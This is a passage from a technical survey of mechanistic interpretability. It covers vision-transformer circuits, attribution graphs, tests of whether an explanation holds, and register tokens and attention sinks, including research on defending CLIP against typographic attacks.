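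They also found 20 circuits for each class, using a different sample of photographs each time. Circuits for the same class had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with a similarity of 0.6 share 150 edges, so a quarter of each circuit is missing from the other. Edges from attention heads varied most. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits, but the circuits still differed even with 128 photographs.

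The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. If either of two heads is enough to detect stripes, Vi-CD can delete one without harm but then has to keep the other. Which one survives can depend on small differences between samples. The search may add to the variation, because each deletion affects all later ones, and the researchers acknowledge that small differences can build up. Either way, an edge's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. An edge that appears in almost every run is a more reliable finding, and about a third of the edges appeared in at least 90 per cent of the runs for their class.

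### Steering a circuit to resist typographic attacks

CLIP can read words in an image. This makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone adds a written word so that the model classifies the image by the word instead of the object. For example, a label reading "iPod" on an apple can make CLIP classify the apple as an iPod.

The researchers used Vi-CD to find the edges through which such text affects OpenCLIP. Here the clean input was the image with the word, and the corrupted input was the same image without it, so the circuit contained the edges that carry the word's effect. They chose 13 words that worked well as attacks. For each component in a circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the text to get a direction v. When the model processed a new image, they changed the component's output h to

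h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

With α = 1, this is the same as removing a direction by projection, except that it leaves h alone when h points away from v. The table gives results before and after steering, averaged over the words:

| Text added to the image | Attack success (%) | Accuracy with the text (%) | Accuracy without any text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
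| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers picked the value of α that reduced attack success by about 90 per cent, so the size of that fall is partly their choice. The loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative. It was less than 1.5 percentage points for large and small text, but 7.2 points for text around the border, which may be too much for a practical defence. Steering the same number of random edges harmed accuracy about as much but reduced attacks far less, so the circuits contained edges that matter for the attack. The researchers seem to have tested each word on circuits found with that same word, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against an unanticipated word.

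A second experiment gave a weaker result. The researchers tested how often OpenCLIP matched ordinary photographs with captions altered to include words for weapons or other dangers. It did so 11.68 per cent of the time, and steering its circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this to about 5 per cent. But steering random edges reduced it to about 9 per cent, so around 40 per cent of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

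### Circuits made of learned features

A Vi-CD circuit shows which heads and blocks exchange information but not what the information is. An edge between two heads in the zebra circuit might carry information about stripes, legs or both. Replacing the nodes with features from sparse autoencoders can make a circuit easier to read and reveal parts that a study of neurons would miss. In InceptionV1, for example, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve features that fill gaps between the orientations of the known curve neurons.

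Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, built such circuits for a standard ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, because some responded to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

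The residual replacement model treats these features as nodes, averages each feature's activation over all the patches, and estimates the importance of an edge from a feature u to a feature d in the next layer:

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

Here m is the class logit minus the average logit over all classes, and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The method picks the most important features in the last layer, then moves back one layer at a time, choosing the features with the strongest edges to those already picked. Earlier methods ranked each feature by its total effect, including effects through features outside the circuit.

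Derivatives in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers also applied a correction that removes or rescales some of the paths used to compute them. They measured faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m circuit − m empty) / (m full − m empty)

where the empty circuit has every feature set to its median. The table gives average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, on 1,500 images:

| Circuit | ViT (%) | DINOv2 (%) | CLIP (%) |
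|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features chosen by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features chosen by edges | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features chosen by edges, corrected derivatives | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons chosen by edges, corrected derivatives | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The correction to the derivatives made the largest difference for DINOv2 and CLIP. Features clearly did better than neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders, but they studied neurons inside the MLP blocks of language models, whereas the "neurons" here are apparently single coordinates of the residual stream, where even Linsefors expects compressed features.

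Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing a circuit harmed the output. Removing it eliminated over 99 per cent of the effect, but removing random features eliminated 78 to 90 per cent, so this test is weak evidence that they had found the right features. In a more useful test, they removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how far the activations of its features in later layers fell. The average fall was about 54 per cent, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits.

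The resulting diagrams are easy to follow. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, Kim and colleagues kept the top three features in each layer of the ViT. Features for green dominated the first six layers, followed by features for round shapes and then round fruits. A feature active only for Granny Smiths appeared three layers from the end. They also traced how the network produces a single feature, by using that feature's activation in place of the class logit, and found that the ViT combines colour contrasts into lines and lines into curves, much as InceptionV1 does. The two networks have very different designs, so this finding gives some support to Olah and colleagues' early claim that similar circuits form in different networks.

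One circuit also contained a misleading cue. A graffiti feature fed the ViT's "freight car" feature, and many of ImageNet's photographs of freight cars include graffiti. Kim and colleagues removed one such feature for each of seven classes, after examining a single image per class. The model became better at telling images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading cue, and its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904 out of 1. Its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. A method that analysed all the training images for each class scored slightly higher, at 0.917. The researchers already knew which classes had misleading cues, so the experiment does not show how easily someone could find an unknown one.

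These simple circuits leave out information. Averaging over patches discards where in the image each feature was active. The method also links one layer's features directly to the next layer's, so it does not show what the attention heads and MLP blocks between them did. Some nodes are uninterpretable error terms, which stand for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The 94.1 per cent is an average over many circuit sizes, so it does not mean that the three-feature diagram of a Granny Smith accounts for 94 per cent of the answer.

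### Attribution graphs for language models

Anthropic's attribution graphs explain how a language model responds to one particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced them on an 18-layer model. The method replaces the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder feature writes only to its own layer, but a cross-layer feature can also write to all later layers. A concept that persists through ten layers may therefore need only one node, whereas in the residual replacement model it would need one in every layer.

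The graph's nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the possible outputs and error nodes for what the transcoder gets wrong. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, also lets researchers set a feature to any value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This check matters because the transcoder only approximates the model and could reach the same output by a different route.

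Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released the method for several popular open models, and describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only partially. A major omission in the original version was attention. The graphs took the attention pattern as given, so they could show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention score is a dot product between a vector for the word that is looking and one for the word it looks at. Each vector is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into a contribution from every pair:

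score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ (feature i at the first word) × wᵢⱼ × (feature j at the second word)

Large terms in this sum show which pairs of features made one word attend to the other. However, the graph becomes much more complicated, and images would complicate it further because they usually contain hundreds of patches. Kim and colleagues avoided attention for this reason. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them.

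### How vision transformers recognise abstract concepts

In October 2026, Ding, Ma and colleagues applied a similar method to images of abstract concepts in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They asked how CLIP can recognise a concept like "angry" when most words in its training captions describe concrete things. They suspected that it relies on metonymy, in which one thing stands for something related to it, as fire can stand for anger. To test this, they used simple icons, which have few of the background cues that complicate photographs.

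They trained a transcoder for each layer and traced a separate circuit for every icon, averaging activations over patches. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the effect of a small change in s on t:

A(s → t) = a(s) × ∂a(t)/∂a(s)

To measure a feature's importance, they gave the concept's logit an importance of 1 and passed this backwards along the positive edges in proportion to their weights. Suppose the "angry" logit receives 3 from a fire feature, 1 from a face feature and −2 from a smile feature. The method leaves out the smile feature because its contribution is negative, and gives fire 3/4 and face 1/4. If two thirds of the fire feature's positive input comes from a feature for red, red gets 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

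Features for colours and simple shapes were the most important type in every layer, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grew with depth. When an icon contained the concept's written name, many paths went from visual features to text features instead. DINOv2, which learned without captions, showed this pattern much more weakly. The researchers studied the same version of CLIP that Vi-CD had steered against typographic attacks. Steering only the early layers still weakened those attacks, which suggests that text may start to influence CLIP before its features are recognisably about text.

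Three people checked 300 of the most important links between concrete features and abstract concepts. Where a majority agreed, 74.6 per cent of the links had a specific relation to the concept, compared with 22.9 per cent of links to a mismatched concept. Only 45.6 per cent were metonymy in the strict sense, so the paper's title describes fewer than half of the links. The important features were also only weakly related to the words that appear with a concept in training captions, with an average correlation of about 0.07. Ding and colleagues reasonably conclude that simple word associations do not explain the circuits, although captions may not mention the visual cues that CLIP learns from.

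The circuits affected CLIP's answers. When the researchers added strong noise to features that made up half of the total importance, the probability of the correct concept fell to about a seventh. The same noise in randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. But the circuits were not quite sufficient. The researchers had to add the most active 3 to 4 per cent of the features outside the circuit to nearly restore the correct concept's logit.

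The labels need more caution. A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and the researchers labelled each feature with the concepts that best matched its activations, keeping only those on the icon's list. Every label therefore fits the picture, even if the feature responds to something else in other images. Each transcoder used 1,024 active features to describe a vector of 768 numbers, which is far from sparse. The researchers also trained the transcoders on photographs instead of icons. The circuits contain only positive edges, so they cannot show inhibition, which InceptionV1 uses to separate opposite curves and CLIP might use to separate an angry face from a smiling one.

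## Testing whether an explanation is true of the network

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it without the rest of the network and comparing its answers with the full network's. A circuit can pass while leaving out half of the mechanism, and two circuits that describe different mechanisms can both pass. They have therefore proposed stricter tests, some for circuits and some for explanations in general.

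### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, defined three tests for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose "Mary" over "John". Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C \ K the circuit without the components in the set K. F(C) is the average value of the correct name's logit minus the other name's logit when researchers replace the activations of all components outside C with averages.

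- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's components, so the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so every component matters in at least one situation.

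Suppose a network has two routes, A and B, that both detect stripes, and a component D that responds to grass but never affects the answer. The network scores 1 if at least one route works, and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: after removing A, the circuit scores 0 and the network 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never changes the score |

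Removing A from the second circuit changes nothing while B still works. In the minimality test, researchers can therefore remove B first and then A. Removing A now changes the result, which shows that A matters too.

GPT-2 Small scores 3.56 on the names task, and the circuit scores 0.46 less, so it keeps 87 per cent of the model's performance. Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads can form more than 67 million sets K. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of similar heads, the circuit's and the model's scores stayed close. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, most of the model's original score, so the circuit is not complete. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was even less complete, but its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so comparing the two on faithfulness alone would favour the worse explanation.

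### Several explanations for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable, meaning that the usual tests could single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or over 45,000 in total.

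They also started with candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For two such algorithms, the researchers looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps and checked each match by swapping activations between runs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

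The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

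Some of these alternatives are harmless. Routes A and B in the stripes example are different circuits, but a complete explanation includes both. Rival algorithms are a more serious problem because they imply different intermediate computations. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that if two minimal explanations are mirror images, as A and B are, neither is simpler. It recommends more varied interventions and reporting all the explanations that still fit.

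Later work found similar problems in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because different subsets of many components can add up to nearly the same total. For example, if four heads contribute 4, 3, 4 and 3 to a logit and the model needs only 6 to give its answer, either the first two heads or the last two are enough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so redundancy does not explain every case. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

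An explanation should at least fit the trained network better than it fits a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's test, probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The test takes little compute, because even 20 random copies can give a p-value below 0.05.

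### Two ways to make features identifiable

Explanations based on features need testing, as those based on circuits do. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) assume that hidden variables, such as how striped or furry an animal is, determine each image. They ask when a network trained to classify the images must represent those variables in a recoverable form. If a layer has at least as many neurons as the number of dimensions the labels require, the best possible classifier represents the relevant information as a linear mixture of the variables. With fewer neurons, the best representation is generally non-linear, and even the mixture cannot be recovered.

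A linear mixture still leaves each neuron responding to several variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that researchers can recover the individual variables under either of two sets of conditions:

- **Complete:** the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, activations are never negative, and training favours small activations. Each neuron then represents one variable.
- **Sparse:** there can be more variables than neurons, but at most k are active at once, and no combination of 2k or fewer variables cancels out in the layer. Only one sparse combination can then have produced any given activation.

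The earlier example of three features stored 120 degrees apart in two neurons meets the sparse condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because stripes, wheels and feathers cancel out when added at equal strength. Stripes plus wheels therefore gives the same activation as feathers at a strength of −1.

These results offer some theoretical support to both sides of the dispute over single neurons, since one set of conditions produces clean neurons and the other produces structure for sparse autoencoders to find. But the proofs assume that training reaches the best possible solution and that such variables exist in the world. In simulations, a method similar to a sparse autoencoder recovered the variables with a correlation of about 0.86 when one was active at a time, and did worse when more were active.

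Nobody knows the true variables in real vision models, so Zhou and Klindt tested the theory indirectly, by checking whether neurons that are easier to interpret have closer matches in other networks. They did in all 12 comparisons among four models. This fits the theory, but it could also happen if some visual patterns are easy for both people and networks to pick out. Sparse autoencoders are unstable between training runs, which suggests that the theory's conditions often fail in practice.

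### From an effect to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience to propose a series of questions that separate an observation about a network from a claim about its mechanism. They expect researchers to return to earlier questions as evidence comes in. The GPT-2 names circuit is a good example to try these questions on because researchers have studied it thoroughly.

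The way researchers measure a circuit affects every later step in testing it. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, because setting the activations to zero gave noisy results. The choice of replacement values can matter a great deal. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons. Researchers should therefore state which replacement values any claim about the circuit depends on.

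Researchers should also treat their choice of explanatory unit as a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues built their circuit from attention heads and left the MLP blocks running in every test. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, so the heads are only part of the mechanism.

Researchers also test whether the model uses the information that a component represents. The heads that detect the second "John" could pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues changed these two signals separately. Changing the position lowered the score at least 88 per cent as much as disrupting the later heads that receive the signal. Changing the name alone had less than 8 per cent of that effect, so the later heads evidently rely on the position.

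A test can also show that a component matters without showing what it does. Disrupting one of the three main name-copying heads lowers the score, but this could happen even if the head copied nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Ablation alone would have been misleading, because removing all three heads lowered the score by only 5 per cent, as backup heads took over.

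Hu and colleagues compare this problem with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so it exaggerates that region's own contribution. In GPT-2, the backup heads hide a contribution, so the experiment underestimates it. Birds also recover over time, whereas GPT-2's backup heads respond within a single run, without any change to the model's weights. In both cases, the measured effect includes the response of the rest of the system.

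After assigning roles to components, researchers have to work out how those roles fit together. In mice, a brain area that prepares movements has one half in each hemisphere. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, it did not recover in time. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other. Wang and colleagues similarly tested connections in GPT-2. Disrupting only the path from the middle heads to the name-copying heads made the latter attend more to "John", as the proposed order of steps predicts. But the sets of heads that showed the circuit was incomplete came from several groups, and the proposed organisation does not explain them.

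Finally, Hu and colleagues ask what stays constant when conditions change. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, adding a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should lead to more errors. When Wang and colleagues added such a sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. These results strongly support the general algorithm. The particular heads may be less constant, because in the larger GPT-2 Medium some of the heads that most affect the answer do not attend to the names. Hu and colleagues cite other studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across model sizes while the components changed, so the algorithm may be a better unit of explanation than the list of 26 heads.

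### Checking every step against a program

Small networks trained on exactly defined problems are useful test cases, because researchers can generate as many inputs as they like and know all the correct answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses two. One does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and earlier researchers had worked out its algorithm. The other decides whether a logical formula such as "(x or y) and (y or not z)" can be true. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that this network first divides the formula into its bracketed conditions and then tries different combinations of true and false, of which there are only 32 for five variables.

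They require an explanation to be a readable program with one step for each part of the network. The researcher also supplies two translations, one from activations to the program's symbols and one back again. The explanation must then pass four tests on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

1. Run the program from the start. After every step, its symbols match those read from the network.
2. Run a single step on symbols read from the network. The result matches the network's next part.
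3. Replace the beginning of the network, up to any point, with the program. The final answer stays the same.
4. Replace any single part of the network with its step. The final answer stays the same.

Tests 2 and 4 check steps one at a time, so passing them does not guarantee that the whole program works. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the program could be wrong on up to half. The original study of the modular-addition network reported evidence similar to that from tests 2 and 4, but not to that from tests 1 and 3. Palumbo and colleagues report that the explanations of both networks satisfy all four.

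They describe the tests as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A complicated translation could perform some of the program's computation, just as a powerful probe can learn a task itself, and two different programs could both pass. Researchers also had to infer the algorithms of these two networks. Setting the weights by hand, as Makelov and colleagues did in their three-unit copying network, is better for checking a method because the correct explanation is known in advance, so a wrong one is easy to spot.

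### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Circuits can also depend on which examples researchers happen to choose, as Vi-CD's did. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against small changes of this kind. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Take a set of photographs of one class and delete each with probability p = 0.6.
2. Search for a circuit using the photographs that remain.
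3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ = 0.95 of circuits, allowing for sampling error. Leave out all the others.

Suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60 per cent of samples the method deletes that photograph anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 0.4, and a component with more than 95 per cent keeps more than 55 per cent. Replacing two photographs could change the share by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which is enough to lose the majority. In general, the guarantee covers this number of changes, rounded down:

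r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With these settings r is 1, although larger datasets allow much larger values.

The paper claims that the certified circuit will not change, but this calculation guarantees only that each component will still appear in most of the circuits. For example, suppose the search includes a component whenever the sample contains at least one of six particular photographs, so that the component appears in 95.3 per cent of circuits. Deleting one of those photographs would reduce this to 92.2 per cent, and the method would drop the component.

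On ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier, certified circuits kept about 34 per cent of the network's channels and classified 95 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Ordinary circuits kept 70 per cent of the channels and scored 83 per cent, while the full network scored 78 per cent. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full network scored 7 per cent.

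These scores do not show that the circuits explain the network. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score. A circuit that scores 87 points more than the network is also not faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense. The neurons that certification removed from the "digital watch" circuit responded mainly to things like hands and wrists. Removing them may produce a better watch detector, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an accurate explanation has to include those neurons.

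The results for GPT-2 are easier to interpret because the full model, the ordinary circuits and the certified ones all scored 100 per cent on the names task. The certified circuit had 58 per cent fewer connections than the ordinary one.

### Whether people can grasp the explanation

Even a correct explanation helps only if people can understand it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network relies on but that humans could never understand, even with good explanations. Mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if most of a network's important behaviour relies on such concepts, so its success depends on what the paper calls weak Explanatory Optimism, the view that humans can understand most of that behaviour. The strong version is that humans can understand all of it. The paper does not argue that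 either version is true.

The argument is convincing if the goal is to understand a whole network, but more modest goals do not require understanding all of it. Gandelsman and colleagues reduced CLIP's reliance on backgrounds without knowing what many of its other heads did. But even the weak version may not be enough to guarantee safety, because the part that nobody understands could produce a rare and dangerous behaviour.

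A long explanation could be as hard to understand as a strange one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and the GPT-2 circuit already has 26 attention heads. Explanatory Optimism allows for extra time and tools, so an explanation could count as understandable if people could check every step, even if nobody could keep it all in mind.

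The evidence so far does not settle whether people can understand the concepts that networks use. When researchers cannot explain a neuron, it could represent a concept unfamiliar to people, or their method could be poor. Cammarata's results with a retrained InceptionV1 suggest that the network's design can also be a cause. Successful explanations are only weak evidence that networks are understandable, because researchers tend to study and publish the clearest cases. Researchers would learn more by choosing components at random, applying strict tests to the proposed explanations, and reporting how many components remain unexplained as methods improve.

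## Using findings to change network design

If researchers understand why a network has a fault, they should be able to design the next one without it. They have changed vision transformers and language models to fix faults they understood, and used a discovery about attention heads to test alternatives to attention. Engineers have also changed networks to improve performance and noticed only later that the changes made the networks easier to interpret. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, for example, used existing improvements that help deep layers learn. Only changes that followed from a finding are evidence that interpretability helps design.

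### Register tokens

Researchers developed register tokens after finding an unexpected difference between two vision transformers, DINO and its successor DINOv2. The program LOST uses a transformer's activations to draw a box around an object, without labelled examples. It worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2, even though DINOv2 did very well on other tasks.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a small number of patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2 per cent of patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers lay mostly in plain areas of background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours, yet the class token drew heavily on them. The researchers trained probes on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained:

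| Token given to the probe | Position in the image identified (%) | Type of aircraft identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7 | 17.1 |
| Outlier patch | 22.8 | 79.1 |
| Class token | not given | 87.3 |

Outliers held less information about their own patches but much more about the whole image. The difference was smaller on ImageNet, where classification accuracy was 69.0 per cent using outliers and 65.8 per cent using ordinary patches. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them as scratch space.

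Probes could not show that the network needed this scratch space, so the researchers tested the explanation by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Each register has a learned starting value that is the same for every image, and the model discards the register at the end. If the explanation was right, the network should use the registers instead of the patches as scratch space.

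In all three kinds of model tested, training with registers removed the outliers from the patches. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe could identify aircraft from the register with 71.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 73.3 per cent for outliers in the same model trained without it, so the register had apparently taken over their role. The table shows the effect on performance. The LOST score is the percentage of images in which the program's box matched a real object.

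| Model | LOST score | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 |
| DeiT-III, trained on labels | 11.7 → 27.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 |

The large gains were in LOST, which depends on clean patch activations. OpenCLIP got slightly worse on LOST, probably because LOST used a part of OpenCLIP's attention calculation that already filtered out the outliers. The benefit is small in some cases, but four registers add less than 2 per cent to the computation.

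Researchers had already added memory tokens to translation models in 2020. The interpretability work gave a reason to use such tokens in vision models and made it possible to predict what they would fix.

### The neurons behind the outliers

Adding registers in this way means training a model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this by working out how the outliers form. In OpenCLIP, the outliers appear after the MLP block of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that block, which Jiang and colleagues named register neurons, are consistently very active at the outlier patches. When the researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero elsewhere, the outlier moved to that patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

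They then moved the outliers out of the image altogether:

1. Find the neurons in the early layers with the highest average activation at outlier patches.
2. Add one extra token to the input, consisting only of zeros.
3. As the model runs, copy each neuron's highest activation to the extra token and set it to zero at every patch.

This edit raised DINOv2's LOST score from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for a version trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3 per cent. The edit hardly changed OpenCLIP's LOST score, which fits the earlier result. Deleting the neurons' activations without providing an extra token cut OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20 per cent, so the model needs the outliers somewhere.

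Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. They located the text in each image with a text-recognition program and moved the outliers onto it, which reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent. Painting over the text worked about as well, reducing the rate to 7.6 per cent, but the result is good evidence that an outlier wipes out the content of the patch it occupies.

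Register neurons also show that labelling neurons by the images that excite them can be misleading. They create scratch space whatever the image shows, so a label such as "plain sky" would miss their function.

### What registers leave unfixed

Later work has complicated the original explanation. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model are about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary patches to lie in repetitive areas. But in a smaller DINOv2 model, some patches that attracted a lot of attention did not have unusually long vectors. Model size does not fully explain the outliers either, since a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one.

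Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the long vectors are only a symptom. They measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the labelled object. The figure was 42.7 per cent for a vision transformer and 68.4 per cent for a convolutional ResNet, for which they used the average of all patches because it has no class token. Adding registers to the transformer removed the long vectors but lowered the figure slightly, to 41.5 per cent.

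Their explanation is that training labels describe the whole image and attention lets any patch draw on any other, so information about the object spreads into the background. When they blanked out the half of the patches that most resembled the class token, accuracy did not fall. The network had therefore stored information about the object in those background patches rather than relying on what they showed.

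Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer raised the share of correctly placed patches from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Shi, Yu and Yang instead propose building the class token from the patches whose activations change least when smoothed, and report gains on 12 benchmarks. A finding also prompted this change, but researchers have had much less time to adopt it than registers.

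Registers have become common in new vision models. *DINOv3* (2025) uses four in a model with 6.7 billion parameters. In a shortened training run, registers removed the long patch vectors. ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.4 to 86.6 per cent, but the ADE20K score fell from 53.2 to 53.0. These small differences are weak evidence of better performance, so the main benefit was cleaner patches. The model also developed another kind of outlier, with very large values in a few dimensions on every patch. Registers did not prevent this, and penalising those dimensions during training harmed performance.

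*ViT-5* (2026) presents an updated vision transformer that also has four registers, and reports cleaner feature maps. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports gains of 0.8 per cent on a video benchmark and 0.3 per cent in image accuracy. *DINO-QPM* (2026) found that registers significantly helped a classifier designed to be interpretable. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), registers carry information between several images, and the model keeps them for later tasks instead of discarding them.

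### Attention sinks in language models

Language models have a similar habit, which follows from the arithmetic of attention. A head gives every available token a score s and converts the scores into weights:

weight on token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Attention weights always add up to 1, even when none of the tokens is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the surplus goes to the first few tokens, which they named attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks made little difference, so their position mattered more than their meaning. Every later token can attend to the first ones, which probably makes them the easiest to train as sinks.

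Suppose a head looks for a name in a text of three tokens that contains no names:

| Situation | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| No sink | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| First token acts as a sink | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 |
| Sink deleted | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With a sink, the head takes almost nothing from the irrelevant tokens. The last row shows what can happen in a long conversation if a program saves memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. Once it drops the first token, the weights on irrelevant tokens jump. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

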